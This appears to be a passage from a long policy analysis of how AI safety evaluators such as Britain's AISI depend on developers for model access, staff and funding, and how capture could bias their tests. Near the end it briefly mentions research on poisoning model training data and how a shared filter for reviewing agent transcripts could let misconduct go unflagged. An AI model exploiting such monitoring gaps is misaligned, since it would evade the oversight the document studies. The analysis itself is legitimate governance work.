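The stated reason is plausible. A model that can find unknown flaws in computer networks is dangerous to anyone who hasn't yet repaired them, and each additional organisation with access makes a leak more likely. But delaying AISI's access also delays the discovery of faults in the model that could harm Americans too.

The official called the review "our policy with every new frontier model". Yet only weeks earlier, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Perhaps American testers had finished with Astra by then, or the policy was newer than the official suggested. Anthropic had written at the launch of Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to expand access to international partners. This makes it less likely that the company was retaliating for AISI's summer report, though it could have had more than one reason.

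The news was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety and had met President Trump two days before Politico's story. Officials in London played down the effect and insisted that the two countries were cooperating closely, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

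Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then lobbied for a reversal, and ministers spoke to American officials and developers at the United Nations and at a gathering that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Telegraph reported a change of policy on 11 October. The next day, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models and had kept its pre-release access to the most powerful ones, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

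The figure of 17 days for this interruption equals the time between Politico's report and The Telegraph's. The White House may have made its request earlier, and 41 days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's speech. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reported request did not mention Google, so the speech was weak evidence about the two companies concerned. By the end of November, though, AISI had published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

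Narayan did not present the agreement as permanent, and said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities and provides for "trusted partners" with early access, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Five Democratic senators complained in August that the standards were opaque (Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). If American senators don't know what the government requires, AISI will find it hard to know what would keep it in favour, which makes planning difficult.

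The episode changes AISI's incentives to publish. Pleasing Anthropic is worth less to AISI if the White House might stop the tests anyway, so the threshold in the last row of the table falls from 1.8 to 0.51. This might make AISI more willing to publish reports that companies dislike, but AISI now also has to consider whether a report will offend the American government. A finding that an American model was dangerous might upset an administration that wants to promote the industry, even if the developer accepted the result.

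### The case for a legal right of access

British governments have for some time considered replacing these arrangements with law. In January 2025 the government said it would put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers (Society for Computers and Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). The next month the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the voluntary agreements would become mandatory and that he was confident Trump would not object (Transformer, *The AI Security era has begun*).

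In July, when an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*). Her reply didn't address access before release. The Joint Committee on Human Rights later pointed out that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block the release of dangerous ones (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*).

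After the autumn's events, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they worked with AISI. The committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps. The first is the lack of agreed limits on risk, and the second is the lack of statutory powers for model access.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers of high-risk systems would have to prove their safety claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access", according to the Society for Computers and Law. Major changes to a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The proposed regulator could pause dangerous training and tests, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service. Its powers would cover development as well as sale, so a company could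 not avoid scrutiny by keeping a model in-house.

A legal duty on developers to provide access could specify enough time, computing and information for a proper test, so evaluators would not have to negotiate for each model. It would also make a critical report less risky for the evaluator, because the developer could not lawfully respond by withholding its next model.

The report acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company could then delay its British launch or decide not to launch there at all. And if the US government banned the export of a model, British law could not make the company break the ban.

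As far as its terms are known, however, the September request was not a ban. Anthropic had no legal duty in Britain to weigh against the request, so it had little to gain by refusing the White House. Such a duty would at least have given the company a reason to ask for an exception and given Britain something to negotiate with, but it might also have made the dispute between the two governments worse.

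The government would normally reply to the committee's report within two months, by January 2027. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds gave an early indication of its view when he warned that Britain could lose its access if testing were compulsory. He was responding to the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, who had suggested a day earlier that developers must allow independent testing. Reynolds added that having "no one to regulate" was as bad as having no regulation (Nation.Cymru).

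His argument is strongest for models that a developer has not yet released anywhere, since it loses no sales by refusing evaluators access, and weaker for models it wants to sell to British businesses. A law could require tests before sale in Britain while leaving earlier access voluntary, though developers might then submit models only when the law required it.

Britain lost some voluntary access without passing any law, so Reynolds also has to explain why voluntary access is safer. Narayan had been more open to compulsion in August, when he told Reuters that the government would look at regulation if it became the right way to secure testing, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. The cybersecurity clause that ministers tabled in October was a partial step towards such regulation.

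An international agreement could deal with foreign governments as well as companies. The committee asked ministers to publish, within three months, objectives for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, including cooperation on model access. Burnham wants the group to agree to oversight by independent experts, but Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. An agreement without the United States would do little for AISI because the models are there.

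AISI could also reduce its dependence by doing more work that needs nobody's permission. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it help build a British industry of AI testers and do more research on how to verify and trace what AI agents do. Other national institutes already use its free testing software, Inspect. In the model, such work lowers v, because AISI would have more to do if a developer withdrew. But it would not give ministers information about the next unreleased AI model.

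### Legal powers in the European Union

A developer that sells in Europe cannot end its dealings with the AI Office by declining to cooperate. It could face a fine of up to 3% of its yearly sales, or €600m for a company with sales of €20bn, whereas AISI has no power to impose fines.

These powers weaken the threat of retaliation. A company could still leave the European market, but it would lose much more by doing so than by withdrawing from a voluntary programme. If a damaging report had a 1% chance of driving the company out, instead of the 20% in the basic example, the gain needed to justify publication would fall from 1.8 to 0.09.

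The AI Office can also ask for documents about training, a power AISI seems to lack. It may still struggle to tell whether the documents are complete, and it needs skilled testers to check them against the model's behaviour and to make good use of its legal right to examine models.

So far the office has mainly used its power to ask questions. That is too little evidence to show whether Europe's legal powers produce better tests than Britain's voluntary access, especially since those powers apply mostly after a model's release.

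### Free credits for the biosecurity programme

Developers can also create dependence by giving a government resources. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, pledged up to £200m in model credits to Britain's biosecurity programme. The programme includes the £100m AI Biosecurity Lab and another £65m for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a life sciences company, will contribute expertise and research support, according to Eastern Eye.

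If the companies provide the full £200m in credits, this will exceed the £165m of public money for the lab and the other biosecurity work. The credits would probably cost the companies less than £200m to provide, because the price of using a model normally includes a margin above the cost of running it. If running costs were 40% of the price, the companies would spend £80m. The government would still save £200m if it would otherwise have bought the same services.

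Scientists have good reasons to accept the credits. They might use the models to spot an outbreak or design a treatment sooner, and the companies have an interest in preventing the misuse of their products. But scientists can spend the credits only on two companies' models, even when a rival's would suit the work better. Biological research can also trigger the filters that developers use to stop weapons makers, so the lab may need special permissions as well as credits.

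The gift could put pressure on AISI's testers through ministers, who have to consider both programmes. The testers don't receive it themselves, so it gives them no direct reason to be lenient. Suppose the government values AISI's access at 1 per period and the credits at 0.5, and fears losing both if a damaging report is published. If the risk is still 20%, the gain needed to justify publication rises from 1.8 to 2.7.

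Even if no company made a threat, a minister worried about the lab's funding could ask AISI to wait a few weeks before publishing. The terms of the pledge therefore matter more than its size. If the companies handed over all the credits at the start and could not cancel them, a critical AISI report would put no existing funding at risk, though ministers might still hope for another gift. If the companies released the credits each year at their own discretion, ministers would have a reason to think about the next instalment whenever AISI found something wrong.

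## The small pool of experts: hiring, pay and the revolving door

Developers employ many of the people who know how to test their models, so public evaluators depend on them for staff as well as for access. In September 2026 Josh Engels, a safety researcher, announced that he had left Google DeepMind for METR, a research organisation. He had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *‘We need more time’* (The Indian Express, 2026). A public evaluator that wanted to hire him would have had to compete with METR and all three developers.

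The evaluators' own technical teams are small. AISI's technical staff and the safety unit of the EU's AI Office together have about 150 people. AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The institute's *About* page later listed more than 100 technical staff. The AI Office had over 140 staff shortly before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, but only about 40 worked in its safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

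### Pay and hiring rules

Outside its senior leadership, AISI paid at most £145,000 (about $195,000) a year in May 2026, according to The Star. The median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000 a year, according to America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. An engineer earning that much would give up over $600,000 by spending two years at AISI. The most sought-after researchers would give up far more. Mint's *Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* reports that some have commanded packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

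AISI can pay £145,000 only by going outside the usual civil service pay scales. Its *Expression of Interest* advertisement for technical staff splits the top salary into £74,605 of base pay and a £70,395 technical allowance. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to base pay, so it is worth about £21,600 a year instead of the £42,000 it would be on the full salary.

CAISI offered almost exactly the same maximum. In December 2025, *Apply on USAJobs*, a notice from its parent institute, NIST, advertised a research scientist job at $120,579 to $195,200. The upper figure is the limit for most federal employees. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* estimates that new PhDs joining AI companies frequently get twice that limit, or about $390,000, and senior researchers at least five times the limit, or close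 to $1m.

The two pay ceilings match, so pay alone cannot explain why AISI has built a much larger team than CAISI. AISI has more money and can recruit from more places. Its *Careers* page says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor visas, whereas CAISI's advertisement required US citizenship. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, is an American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Security vetting still limits what some foreign recruits can do, because the standard clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain and the highest usually requires ten.

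US agencies can fill technical AI jobs until 2028 using direct-hire authority, which lets them skip most of the normal selection process. The America First Policy Institute thinks this helps agencies choose among candidates, but that attracting candidates is harder. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that testers could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported.

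Congress has considered paying a few government experts more. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the center hire up to 15 experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president. That salary is below $300,000, still less than many new PhDs can get from a developer. Another House bill, described by Cybersecurity Dive, would also allow pay above the usual limits and give the center $300m over three years.

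A larger budget would matter more than a higher pay limit. At $500,000 each, 20 testers would use up CAISI's entire $10m budget, leaving nothing for computing. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concludes that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive for the federal government, and recommends ways to bring in outside experts quickly during a crisis. Such arrangements would do little for routine testing, which needs people available whenever a new model arrives.

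The EU's AI Office has the hardest time recruiting. In autumn 2025 its advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, though EU staff pay little tax. Staff must be EU citizens, and Transformer describes pressure to balance the nationalities of all 27 member states. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime. The office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser post had closed the previous December.

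The office has kept growing, from about 125 staff then to over 140, but its next recruits will get little job security. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes about 40 posts for 2027, all subject to the budget. Recruits will start on a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a total of six years. Some of the posts are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so fewer than 40 will be for testers.

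| | AISI | CAISI/CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised technical pay | £65,000–£145,000 (about $87,000–$195,000) | $120,579–$195,200 | About $55,000–$120,000, with low tax |
| Who can apply | Almost any nationality for technical jobs | US citizens | EU citizens |
| Main exemption | Technical allowance on top of base pay | Direct hiring for technical AI jobs | None on pay; contract staff must still pass an EU test |

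### Where staff come from and where they go

Several of AISI's leaders came from developers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. In 2024 the US institute named Paul Christiano, who had earlier run a research team at OpenAI, as head of AI safety (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The EU's AI Office hired Simon Möller from Google.

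The most prominent person to move in the other direction is Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute. During her year in charge, the institute reached agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She left in February 2025, soon after the change of president, and Concordia's *People* lists her as Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments. There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job influenced the agreements, one of which was with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Outsiders cannot check much further because nobody has published when she and Anthropic first discussed the job.

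Other well-known leavers did not join developers. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he left for family reasons after about two years and planned to start a nonprofit research organisation. The Cabinet Office says Leung remains AISI's vice-chair and has taken a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create AISI, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

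Staff also move between public bodies. Friederike Grosse-Holz went from AISI to the EU's AI Office, and at least two people went the other way in 2025. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director before Henry de Zoete, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. These recruits have fewer ties to developers, though an intelligence agency has its own interests.

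This list covers people whose jobs attract attention, so it provides little information about the other testers. The evaluators do not publish how long their technical staff stay or how many leave for developers. Researchers could work out some of this from public CVs, as economists have done for bank regulators.

The longer testers stay at an institute, the fewer of them are looking for their next job at any given time. If 100 testers each stayed exactly two years and started looking six months before they left, 25 would be looking at any time, and the institute would have to replace 50 a year. If they stayed four years, about 12 would be looking and 25 would need replacing each year. But testers who have been away from developers for years may know less about how the newest models work.

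CAISI has changed directors much faster. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as director within days, after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, and his successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. ABC News reported in November that others had also left the center.

### How a future job could change a test

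Critics of the revolving door fear that officials will go easy on a company that might hire them. Economists call this the rent-seeking or quid pro quo theory. The human capital theory predicts that ambitious officials will instead be tough in order to show their skill, because companies want employees who understand the rules and can find problems. In a 1995 version of this argument by the economist Yeon-Koo Che, the chance of a job in industry gives regulators a reason to become more expert.

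Both effects can operate at once. Say n employers might hire a tester, who is about to report a serious flaw in one developer's model. Let a be the fall in the expected number of job offers from that developer, and b the rise in the expected number from each of the others, which have seen the tester's skill. Reporting the flaw helps the tester's career if

(n − 1)b > a.

With a = 0.12 and b = 0.02, the report improves the tester's job prospects only if there are more than seven potential employers. With five, it lowers the tester's expected number of offers by 0.04, a loss of $40,000 if each offer is worth $1m. With ten, it raises the expected number by 0.06, a gain of $60,000.

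The number of possible employers therefore matters, counting nonprofits such as METR as well as developers. Publicity also matters, because if AISI reports a flaw only to the developer concerned, rival companies never see the tester's skill, so b is zero and only the loss remains.

Developers also need people who can break their safeguards. A red-team member who gets through ChatGPT's defences in six hours gives OpenAI a good reason to hire them. OpenAI might be less keen to hire an AISI director who insisted on publishing the result just before a launch. We should therefore expect the revolving door to encourage evaluators to attack models skilfully but discourage them from publishing unwelcome results.

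### Evidence from other industries

Some of the best evidence for the quid pro quo theory comes from patent examiners, many of whom later join the law firms that file patent applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied more than a million applications to the US patent office. They found that examiners granted roughly 10% to 20% more patents to the firms that later hired them than would otherwise be expected.

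Much of the leniency extended to other firms where the examiner might have wanted to work, and it was strongest in years when firms were hiring. A better understanding of the future employer's applications would not easily explain this pattern. Other inventors also cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker applications.

Credit analysts judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings of the future employer with another agency's ratings of the same company over time. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings shortly before moving, by less than one step on the rating scale on average. They did not inflate the ratings of the other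 companies they covered, so general leniency cannot explain the result.

An average change of a fraction of a step can reflect a few large changes among many accurate ratings. Career incentives also do not always corrupt analysts. Elisabeth Kempf's *The job rating game* (2020) found that investment banks were more likely to hire analysts whose ratings had been accurate.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, fit the human capital theory better. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal (2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had been tougher in court, as measured by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive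 as a defendant, among other things. In Washington, however, the researchers found some signs that these lawyers had gone easy on defendants.

*The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation* (2014), by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, uses a large collection of public CVs to track the careers of American bank regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when banks were doing well, and also when enforcement was strict. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that banks were hiring officials as a reward for leniency.

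"The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation" favours a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which strict and complicated rules make regulators' knowledge more valuable to banks. An official might then prefer needlessly complex rules because companies would later pay for help with them. An AI evaluator could similarly design tests that companies could understand only by hiring its former staff.

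| Setting | Main evidence | Theory it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | More than a million applications; roughly 10–20% more grants to future employers | Quid pro quo |
| Credit analysts | Ratings of future employers rose by a fraction of a step | Quid pro quo |
| SEC lawyers | 336 lawyers and 284 cases; tougher results before moves to defence firms | Human capital, except in Washington |
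| Bank regulators | Public CVs; more departures during strict enforcement | Regulatory schooling |

Credit rating is the closest of these to AI testing. An analyst repeatedly judges a few large companies, often using private information they provide, and may later work for one of them. AISI's testers are in much the same position. Patent examiners are public officials, like AISI's staff, but they deal with far more firms, and their usual future employers are the applicants' lawyers. Bank regulators also examine companies in private, but Lucca and colleagues tracked regulators' moves between jobs, not their decisions about the firms that later hired them.

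Evaluators are most like credit analysts when they word and publish reports, where judgment matters most. Red-team attacks are more like the SEC's court cases, because success is easy to recognise and the skill is useful to both sides. AISI's senior staff decide what to publish, so their next jobs probably matter more than those of junior testers.

Nobody can yet repeat the credit analysts' study with AI evaluators, because far too few evaluators have left their jobs and because AISI and CAISI do not publish ratings of the same models on the same scale.

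### Shares, outside roles and the offer to return

A shareholding gives an evaluator a more immediate financial interest than an uncertain future job, because the shares can lose value on the day AISI publishes a report. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and AISI's chair, was an early backer of Anthropic. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and last updated in February 2025, describes what he agreed to do about this when he took charge of the taskforce that became AISI.

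He had four investments directly within the taskforce's scope. He sold his shares in Anthropic and in two smaller AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera. He arranged to receive no personal gain from his shares in the fourth, the image-generation company Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, another AI company, although officials had not considered it within scope.

The agreement set the sale price at the shares' value in June 2023, when Hogarth became chair, although he sold them later, so nothing he did in the job could change what he received. The agreement also proved expensive for him. The Star reported that Anthropic was worth about $4bn at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900bn, 225 times as much. A £10,000 stake could have grown to as much as £2.25m, before dilution from later share issues. Hogarth told the paper that he had a mortgage and that the decision was not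 trivial.

This was a strong response to the most obvious conflict, but Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, an investment firm. He agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions about companies directly within AISI's scope, except for passive minority stakes held through funds. He also agreed to stay out of government purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share private information from AISI with outside interests.

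An investor who knows what an unreleased model can do may also know which software companies it will put out of business, and many of those companies would fall outside AISI's scope. Even an investor who keeps this information secret can find it hard to ignore when deciding whether to invest in one of them. There is no evidence that Hogarth misused information in this way, but a rule against sharing it would not cover such use.

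The public knows about these arrangements because the code for board members requires Hogarth, as a public appointee, to declare his interests. There appears to be no similar public register for AISI's testers, some of whom previously worked for developers and may have received shares as part of their pay. If a tester held $2m of shares in a developer and a damaging report lowered the share price by 2%, the tester would lose $40,000, about a fifth of AISI's top technical salary.

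American ethics rules often require officials to sell such shares, and the America First Policy Institute says this deters experts from joining the government. A private company may also limit when its shareholders can sell. Hogarth's fixed price is one way to handle a delayed sale, but it requires a buyer who will agree to it. The new recruit also gives up any later growth in the shares' value, as well as the higher salary.

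An understanding that a tester can return to a former employer is harder to detect than shares, because the company may never put it in writing. It has value only while the tester and the company remain on good terms. The conflict is even more direct for temporary staff who have another job to return to. AISI uses some secondments, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers and work with nonprofits. These arrangements need not involve developers, and a university researcher on leave would raise much less concern than an OpenAI employee.

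The America First Policy Institute also proposes a reserve of technical experts who could spend up to 130 days a year in government without leaving the private sector. This could help the government with projects unrelated to the experts' employers. But it would be a poor way to staff an evaluation of a developer's model if the testers spent the rest of the year working for that developer or one of its rivals.

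### The case for hiring from developers

An evaluator that refused to hire anyone with industry experience would avoid some of these conflicts, but it might miss dangerous flaws. Former developer staff know how companies train models and where their safeguards tend to fail. They can guess what a developer has left out of its explanation and ask about it.

Kratsios wants experts to come for "tours of duty", and The Star found that some AISI staff use the same phrase. Short terms let people work for the government without permanently giving up an industry career. They also bring in recent knowledge, but they mean more testers will be looking for their next job at any given time.

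Many recruits also seem to care about the work itself. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination on AI was important and under-resourced. Two years later he still thought governments had a crucial role, and he had become more critical of his old industry. He now believed his "AI lab blinders" had made him underestimate independent research, and that groupthink was one reason companies' safety teams pursued a narrow range of ideas. This is one person's account, but it shows a former developer employee can become more independent in government.

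Accepting lower pay at AISI is weaker evidence of public spirit than it looks, because the experience can raise later pay. Someone who gives up $600,000 over two years there, but then earns $150,000 a year more because of the experience, recovers the money in four years, so critics could call the pay cut an investment. But the same calculation supports the human capital theory, since a tester has to learn something at AISI to get that raise. Testers' later careers would help to distinguish the motives. Irving's plan to start a nonprofit fits public motivation better than a return to DeepMind would have.

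Political hostility to industry experience also makes it harder to hire experts. After Burns's removal, a researcher at Anthropic might reasonably doubt that a job at CAISI would last, whatever it paid. An evaluator can control conflicts of interest by asking recruits what shares and job offers they have now. If it excludes people solely because of their former employers, it loses their skill even when they no longer have anything to gain from those companies.

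### Recusal when there are only a few developers

The usual answer to a conflict of interest is recusal, which means staying out of decisions in which a person has a stake. A food inspector who owns shares in one restaurant can leave that restaurant to a colleague and inspect hundreds of others. But a specialist at AISI who stayed out of everything involving OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would miss a large part of the institute's most important work.

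Small teams make this worse. Suppose a biological test needs three specialists, AISI has four, and each has a 30% chance of a conflict involving the developer. The probability that at least three can take part is

0.7⁴ + 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.65.

AISI would be unable to staff about a third of these tests. With ten specialists, it could almost always staff them. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, but they work on different subjects, including cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, and an expert in one cannot always replace an expert in another.

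Recusal is also less effective when the companies are close rivals. A tester with shares in Anthropic has a reason to be lenient towards Anthropic and harsh towards OpenAI. If the tester held $2m of Anthropic shares and a damaging report on OpenAI raised their value by 1%, the tester would gain $20,000. Keeping the tester away from Anthropic's models would not remove the incentive to be harsh towards OpenAI, so selling the shares would be a better solution.

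Senior leaders are the hardest to replace. Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI, and Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. A rule that barred people from all work on a former employer would have kept both of them from working on OpenAI's models, and Irving from working on Google's as well. It would also have made it hard for them to work on reports that compared several companies' models. AISI's website lists their former employers but does not mention any recusal.

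Such a strict rule would probably do more harm than good, because a job that ended years ago creates much less of a conflict than shares or a current job offer. But a narrower rule depends on staff disclosing when they start talking to a developer about a job. The evidence from credit analysts suggests that staff's judgment is most at risk at that point. They also have the most reason to keep quiet then, since they might not get the job and their colleagues would know they had tried to leave.

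## Shared assumptions and correlated errors among evaluators

AISI's testers might make the same mistakes as the developers even if AISI barred everyone who owned shares in a developer or wanted to work for one. People who learned their trade at the same few companies, and still meet their old colleagues, tend to share assumptions. If one of those assumptions is wrong, several evaluators may repeat the same error, and their agreement may be mistaken for confirmation.

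### Cultural capture

American bank regulators relaxed many rules in the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Some may have hoped for jobs at banks, but many seem to have believed that freer markets would help the public. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls this cultural capture and argues that it can get an industry everything it would want from capture without offering anyone money or a job.

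Officials more readily accept the views of people they see as members of their own group, as higher in status, or as part of their social circle. In 2010, when a team from the new consumer protection agency visited a large financial firm, an executive there mistook an official from the firm's usual bank regulator for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the official replied. Such regulators typically keep staff on site at large firms, which helps to explain the remark. On social circles, Kwak cites a study of supermarket cashiers, whose work rate depended on that of the colleagues who could see them, but only if they often shared shifts.

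Kwak expects cultural capture to be strongest where officials resemble the industry's staff and know many of them, where the industry has high status and a social purpose officials can believe in, and where the issues are technical. AI testing fits these conditions well. AISI describes itself as "a startup in government" and advertises its senior recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

But people also choose employers whose aims they share. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often join because they want to protect the environment. Someone who takes a pay cut to join AISI because they fear AI may see themselves as a check on developers.

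Cultural capture is difficult to prove. Kwak wrote in a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), that the hard part was distinguishing it from ordinary ideology. A tester may also agree with Anthropic because they have seen good evidence. But cultural capture may last longer than bribery, because an official who sincerely holds the industry's view, unlike a corrupt one, has no reason to change sides for a better offer.

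In *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) tried to measure part of this using anonymous questionnaires from 254 supervisors at the Dutch central bank and the Dutch financial markets authority. Supervisors rated, for example, how strongly they agreed that criticism of the financial sector felt like a personal insult. Those who had worked in finance longer identified with the sector more, and those who identified with it more performed slightly worse.

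The standardised coefficient was −0.17. A supervisor who scored one point higher on identification would score about 0.12 of a point lower on performance, with both measured on seven-point scales. The effect almost disappeared among supervisors who identified strongly with their own profession. The regression results imply a coefficient of about −0.03 for them, compared with −0.37 for those with a weak professional identity.

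This is weak evidence of capture. The supervisors estimated how their bosses would rate them, and the questions were about whether they did their duties, not whether they were lenient. Before the researchers controlled for other factors, the correlation between identification and performance was only −0.05, which could easily be due to chance. Veltrop and colleagues later examined leniency directly, using an experiment and a survey at two Dutch supervisory agencies, and found that identifying with the sector increased it.

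The Dutch results give AISI a reason to make evaluation a profession with its own standards, since waiting for recruits to stop identifying with their old employers may not work. In the 2014 survey, supervisors who had spent longer in the public job identified slightly more with finance. Some people do change, as Geoffrey Irving's account of losing his "AI lab blinders" at AISI shows.

### Information capture

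Officials can also lose control of a decision because they have too much to read. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how this happens when American agencies write rules. The law requires an agency to consider everything companies and campaigners send it, but doesn't require submissions to be short or clear. Wagner calls this filter failure. As technical material piles up, groups with less money or expertise drop out, and the agency hears mainly from industry. She calls the result information capture, and argues that it can defeat officials determined to resist it, even if no company intends it.

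In American consultations on AI, Tran and colleagues found little sign that public comments alone have this effect. AISI is also less exposed than a rule-making agency because it doesn't have to answer every submission and produces much of its own evidence. But there is now an overwhelming amount of that evidence too. An agent working on a long task can leave a record far longer than anyone has time to read, and a test may need dozens of runs.

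In October 2026 AISI released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely. Evaluators need filters like this, but people never see what a filter leaves out. If ten institutes used the same filter, all ten could miss any kind of misconduct it failed to flag.

### What evaluators have in common

Many evaluators routinely use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. According to AISI, by June 2026 Apollo Research was building all its new evaluations on Inspect, METR called it "absolutely central" to its work, and other government institutions had adopted it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry standard.

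Apollo had good reasons to switch to Inspect, which had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* argues that the benefits grow as more people use the same framework. A bug in Inspect could affect the results of everyone who uses it, but more than 240 people have contributed to the code, which makes it more likely that someone will notice the bug.

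Shared test questions are a bigger risk than shared software. AISI maintains both Inspect and a collection of more than 200 ready-made tests that run on it. In 2024 AISI said the collection included most of the benchmarks developers commonly reported. An evaluator that relies on it can start quickly, but will often repeat tests the developers have already run. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, warn that benchmark questions can leak into training data. Every evaluator that used those questions would then overestimate the same model.

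Evaluators can also adopt developers' definitions of danger. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. In February 2025 AISI published papers on how structured safety arguments could help developers apply their safety frameworks. If a threshold is too high, the developer and an evaluator that uses it will both accept a dangerous model.

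AISI has announced several other links of this kind.

| What evaluators share | Example | Error that could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Research with developers | A study of data poisoning with Anthropic (October 2025); a research agreement with Google DeepMind (December 2025) | Both sides overlook the same kind of failure |
| Outside contractors | Work with the company Irregular on computing budgets in cyber tests (early 2026) | The contractor brings the same flawed method to every client |
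| Threat models, or assumptions about who might attack and how | A joint AISI and CAISI assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model (July 2026) | Both institutes leave out the same attack |
| Funders | The Alignment Project, a £27m fund with several partners, which chose its first 60 projects in February 2026 | Researchers avoid questions that the funders find uninteresting |

Working with a developer can produce results that don't suit the industry. The study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that attackers could corrupt a model's training data more easily than people had thought.

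Funding is harder to judge because its main effect may be that some research is never proposed. If the Alignment Project spent its whole £27m on the first 60 projects, they would receive £450,000 each on average. Many of the people best qualified to criticise AISI's methods might want one of those grants. A philanthropist who supported several evaluators could influence them in the same way without commenting on a result. Philanthropy also pays for work on testing standards. Gifts from supporters of RAND, an American research organisation, funded Paskov and colleagues' proposal for an EU standards taskforce, and the paper does not name the donors.

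### How many independent opinions?

Suppose n evaluators estimate the same quantity, such as the probability that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Each estimate is the truth plus an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two evaluators have correlation r. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of

σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

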